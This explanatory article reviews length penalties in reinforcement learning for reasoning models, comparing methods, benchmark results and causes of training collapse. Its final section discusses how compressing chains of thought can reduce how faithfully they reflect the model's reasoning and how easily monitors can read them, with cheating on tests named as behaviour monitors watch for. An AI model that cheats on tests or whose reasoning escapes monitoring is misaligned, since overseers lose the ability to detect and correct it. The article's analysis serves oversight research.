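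Microsoft first kept the maximum response length at 8,000 tokens because long reasoning rarely helps a weak model and takes a lot of compute to generate. Each doubling of the limit on the way to 128,000 also weakened the length penalty. For a question with an 80% pass rate, a 4,000-token response receives a penalty of 0.10 when the limit is 8,000 and 0.0125 when it is 64,000. At 128,000, Microsoft removed the penalty by setting its weight to zero. It gives no separate reason for this, but says that the weaker penalty at higher limits let the model explore longer reasoning. Removing the penalty continues in that direction. The removal spared the 4,000-token response a penalty of less than 0.01, and would spare a 64,000-token response to the same question a penalty of 0.10.

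Microsoft did not publish a matching run without the penalty, so outsiders cannot tell how many tokens the penalty saved. Nohara and colleagues tested a nearly identical penalty at several strengths, using the same number of training steps each time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained with the best setting scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens when trained without a penalty. Across most of their models and tests, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

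Nohara and colleagues found that the decline occurred because individual answers varied more widely as responses got longer, even though the most common answer to a question kept becoming more accurate. The best length therefore depends on how the model is used. Someone who takes a single answer may want a fairly strong length penalty, while someone who takes a majority vote over many answers may prefer the model that writes more.

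CODA goes further by rewarding length on hard questions. If more than 75% of the model's rollouts for a question are right, longer right answers get a smaller reward. If fewer than 25% are right, longer right answers get a larger one. Between those limits, length doesn't affect the reward. Wrong answers always get zero. For example, if 15 of 16 rollouts are right, a right answer one standard deviation longer than average gets 0.89, and one that much shorter than average gets 0.96. If only two are right, the longer answer gets 1.07 and the shorter one gets 1.03.

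Wu, Xie and colleagues compared CODA with plain GRPO and with the uniform penalty on right answers. Every run used the same questions, with 16 rollouts per question and 314 steps. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model are below, with average token counts in brackets.

| Test | GRPO | Uniform penalty | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school problems) | 92.5% (825) | 92.5% (391) | 92.5% (311) |
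| MATH | 87.8% (2,270) | 87.5% (1,801) | 87.6% (1,700) |
| AIME 2024 | 29.6% (8,077) | 25.4% (7,327) | 29.6% (8,023) |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1% (7,389) | 20.8% (6,247) | 22.9% (7,275) |

On the easiest test, both penalties cut token use by more than half without lowering accuracy. On AIME, the uniform penalty lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so any one of these drops could be chance, but accuracy fell on both exams for all three models, which have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

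CODA kept its accuracy on AIME mainly because it barely shortened its responses there, using about 1% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 2% fewer on AIME 2025. Across all eight tests, its responses were 16% shorter than GRPO's. The reduction would be much larger for a service that mostly receives simple questions and much smaller for one that mostly receives hard problems.

When Wu, Xie and colleagues gave the bonus for long answers on hard questions to wrong answers too, responses became much longer and accuracy did not improve. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a bonus could help much on the hardest questions. For each question, it compared responses of different lengths from three Qwen models. Accuracy was highest near the typical length of a right answer on questions that a model solved some of the time, but length made little difference on questions that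 it nearly always or almost never solved. However, the paper compared finished responses and did not test different length budgets.

Other designs differ mainly in when the penalty applies. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only the last stretch before the maximum length. The penalty is smaller on hard questions, but a truncated response always receives the full penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalises a long rollout only if the model already solves the question and has also produced a shorter solution. It reports responses 20–40% shorter with equal or better accuracy. A model trained this way only on mathematics also wrote shorter responses to programming and general-knowledge questions.

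### Penalties that change during training

Even a constant penalty can have different effects at different stages of training. Muse Spark's responses, for example, grew longer, then shorter, then longer again. Meta calls the middle stage "thought compression" and reports that the model improved by thinking longer both before and after it.

Meta has not published the formula, but group-based training offers a plausible explanation. While a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference in reward between them outweighs a small length penalty. Once every rollout is correct, the rewards differ only by length, so training favors shorter responses. When those responses become hard to shorten further, most of the remaining reward lies in problems that the model still fails, where longer reasoning may help again. Without a matching run that had no penalty, it is unclear whether the compressed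 stage helped the model or only saved compute.

LEASH adjusts the penalty on purpose. The developer sets a target length $L_t$, and a right answer longer than the target loses

$$\lambda\left(\frac{|o_i|}{L_t}-1\right).$$

After each step, the weight $\lambda$ rises if the average response is longer than the target and falls if it is shorter. With a target of 4,000 tokens and $\lambda$ = 0.1, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. If responses average twice the target, the smaller of the two adjustment rates in the study adds 0.005 to $\lambda$ per step, so the weight would double from 0.1 to 0.2 in 20 steps. Wrong answers earn −1 whatever their length, because −1 is the minimum reward.

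Li and colleagues compared this with a fixed weight on two models. The table shows changes from the starting model, averaged over four mathematics competitions.

| Starting model | Target | Penalty | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 4,000 | Fixed | 58% | −1.6 points |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 4,000 | Adjusted | 63% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 12,000 | Fixed | 18% | −2.1 |
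| Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 12,000 | Adjusted | 26% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 8,000 | Fixed | 38% | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 8,000 | Adjusted | 38% | −5.5 |

The adjusted penalty does better in the first two pairs and about equally well in the last. But Li and colleagues tried only one fixed weight per target. An adjusted weight can grow well beyond its starting value, so a larger fixed weight might have done as well.

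The stronger Qwen model lost accuracy at both targets. With the 8,000-token target and the adjusted penalty, it lost 2.7 points on AMC and 8.1 on AIME 2025. Its responses initially averaged about 13,000 tokens on AMC and over 21,000 on AIME 2025, so the same target required a much larger reduction on AIME 2025, the harder exam.

### Credit for parts of a response

All of these methods give a whole response one score, although a long response may contain both the step that found the correct answer and later reasoning that abandoned it. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, presented in 2025, scores stretches of reasoning by how much they improve the final answer's accuracy. In July 2026, Lee, Dai and colleagues introduced DASH in *Know When to Stop*, a version that needs less compute because it uses the answers a model writes while reasoning.

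Suppose the right answer is 12 and the reasoning arrives at 10, then 12, then 12 again, and ends with 10. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in this response. DASH splits the response at each of the four answers. It raises the probability of the segment that led to the first 12, gives the segment that confirmed 12 a smaller increase, and lowers the probability of the segment that changed the answer back to 10. DASH also gives the whole response partial credit, which shrinks as the text after the right answer grows.

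Lee, Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DASH added to Dr. GRPO. Its average accuracy on four hard mathematics tests was 59.5%, compared with 58.1% for Dr. GRPO alone, but its responses were almost exactly the same length. Explicit changes of approach appeared 41% less often. Accuracy was 3.1 points higher on AIME 2024 but 2.8 points lower on AIME 2025, so the average improvement may be partly luck. On the easier MATH500, a DASH model scored 1.7 points below the starting model. DASH also needs answers that a program can find in the middle of the text, which limits it to subjects such as mathematics and programming.

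For comparison, the team gave plain GRPO a bonus for short correct answers. This left average accuracy unchanged but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 61.8% to 58.5%.

### How much of the saving comes from the length control?

RL can shorten a model's responses even when it rewards only correctness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with several rewards for 1,200 steps each in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. Their best length control cut responses on MATH500 by 62%, from 5,553 tokens to 2,134. But a reward for correctness alone had cut them to 4,091 tokens by step 1,000, with accuracy unchanged at 88.8%. Compared with that run, the length control made responses 48% shorter.

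DeepScaleR-Preview was trained mainly for accuracy, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model as many length-control studies. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it wrote 39% fewer tokens than that model on AIME 2024 and scored 10.3 points higher. Wu and colleagues' recipe cut the average response from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. A version that did not truncate unusually long responses averaged 6,879, so about 83% of the saving came from the 8,000-token cap and the rest of the training.

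Testing on R1-Distill models makes length controls look good for another reason. These models were trained to imitate worked solutions, without RL, so almost any sound RL run can raise their accuracy and hide the accuracy lost to the length penalty. The Qwen3 Thinking model started from a much higher score and had less room to improve, and its losses in the LEASH experiment were clear.

The CODA comparison and the one by Nohara and colleagues are fairer because every run had the same number of steps. But shorter responses use less compute per step, so with equal GPU-hours the models that produced them could have trained for more steps. This puts the length penalties at a slight disadvantage, but it explains their lower AIME accuracy only if the extra steps would have closed the gap.

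### When responses collapse

A length penalty can also greatly reduce accuracy. In one run, Lee, Lee and colleagues subtracted from the reward 0.3 times the fraction of the length limit that a response used. After 400 steps, accuracy on MATH500 was still 86.8%, with 41% fewer tokens. By step 1,200, the average response had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy had fallen to 68.0%. The AIME 2025 score fell from 30% to zero.

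GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can turn a tiny length penalty into a large advantage. In a group of four wrong answers of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the penalty separates the shortest from the longest by only 0.001 of reward. But the standard deviation is also tiny, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The shortest wrong answer therefore has a larger advantage than a right answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong, where the advantage is +1. Making the penalty ten times weaker would not change these advantages, because its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

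Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a trivial difference in length gets as much weight as a large one. Lee, Lee and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge, since GRPO's formula keeps every advantage in a group of 16 between −3.87 and +3.87. DLER avoids the problem by dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, and CODA avoids it by not dividing at all.

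They conclude that a graded length penalty on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. All eight runs with such a term collapsed, compared with one of six runs that applied length rewards only to right answers or used a simple threshold. In a closer test they varied the weight on wrong answers, and even 0.01 was followed by collapse. This test is less convincing than it looks:

- They ran the version with no charge on wrong answers twice, and one of those runs collapsed too. If every version had a 50% chance of collapse, all three weights above zero would fail together one time in eight.
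- The reward formula printed for these runs gives a *longer* wrong answer slightly more reward, the opposite of what their theory assumes. If the code matches the formula, the theory can't explain these collapses.

A length penalty on wrong answers need not make training fail, since Microsoft applied one through long stretches of MAI-Thinking-1's training. Two features of its recipe protect against the magnified penalty. The penalty is zero when every rollout fails, because the pass rate is zero. Microsoft also trains only on questions with a pass rate between 10% and 80%, which excludes groups whose rollouts nearly all pass or nearly all fail, where length would decide the advantages.

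The same magnification can affect groups in which every answer is right, which may explain the collapse in the run without a penalty on wrong answers. The remedy from Lee, Lee and colleagues reduces the bonus for brevity by 5% whenever recent accuracy has dropped by more than two points, and otherwise raises it by 2%. It also compares a response's length with the lengths of the model's recent correct answers instead of a fixed limit. The model trained this way did not collapse, and it scored 88.4% on MATH500, compared with 88.8% for the original. On the easiest problems, it used 79% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Although training was stable, accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, with 53% fewer tokens.

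### Leaving the choice to the user

A length penalty sets a price on tokens, and the right price depends on the user. Wu, Xie and colleagues write the value of spending $n$ tokens on question $q$ as

$$U_q(n)=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid q,n)-\lambda\,C(n),$$

where $C(n)$ is the cost of the tokens and $\lambda$ is how much that cost matters compared with a right answer. More reasoning is worthwhile as long as it adds more to the first term than to the second. Suppose 10,000 extra tokens cost $0.10 and raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 92%. They are worth buying only if a right answer is worth more than $5. A developer can measure the two percentages but can't know what the answer is worth to each customer.

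Effort settings let users choose how much a model reasons. A developer can train a model to respond to labels such as "low" and "high" by including them in the prompts during RL and penalizing each token more heavily under "low". Kimi K3's penalty for exceeding a budget serves a similar purpose. Muse Spark's most thorough mode, called Contemplating, has several agents reason in parallel, so it uses more compute without making the user wait for one very long chain of reasoning.

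Lowering a model's effort setting saves tokens but often reduces accuracy on hard tasks, as the 2026 effort tests showed. Training with a good length penalty changes the model itself, so that it needs fewer tokens at each setting to reach the same accuracy. Effort settings also share some of L1's weakness, because a user who picks low effort may not realise that the question is hard.

### What shorter reasoning means for oversight

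People and monitoring programs also read chains of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites 2025 work that raised the concern that pressure to be brief could remove the passages that explain a model's decisions.

Training for shorter responses may remove text that is useful for overseeing a model. In *ExpThink* (2026), length training cut the number of reasoning steps by 63%, uses of "But" by 79% and uses of "Wait" by 86%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Microsoft likewise intended its penalty to remove "redundant loops and hedging behavior". Most of that text probably didn't improve the answer, but an overseer may want to see where a model hesitates or changes its plan, and accuracy scores don't measure whether those passages are gone.

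The October 2026 study tested this concern using several methods of shortening reasoning. Faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, mostly fell after training. This was mainly because the models' final answers became less consistent, rather than because the reasoning had lost information. Monitorability fell in some cases but not others. When it fell, the drop was larger the more training had compressed the reasoning relative to the original model, regardless of the final length.

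If training shortens one model's reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 and another's from 1,500 to 1,200, the first model still writes more. But its reasoning has shrunk by 80% and the second's by only 20%, so by this finding the first is more likely to have become harder to monitor. A minimum length for chains of thought would therefore be a poor safeguard. Developers would learn more by running the same monitor on a model before and after length training, and by doing this for each training method, since the methods encourage shorter responses in different ways.
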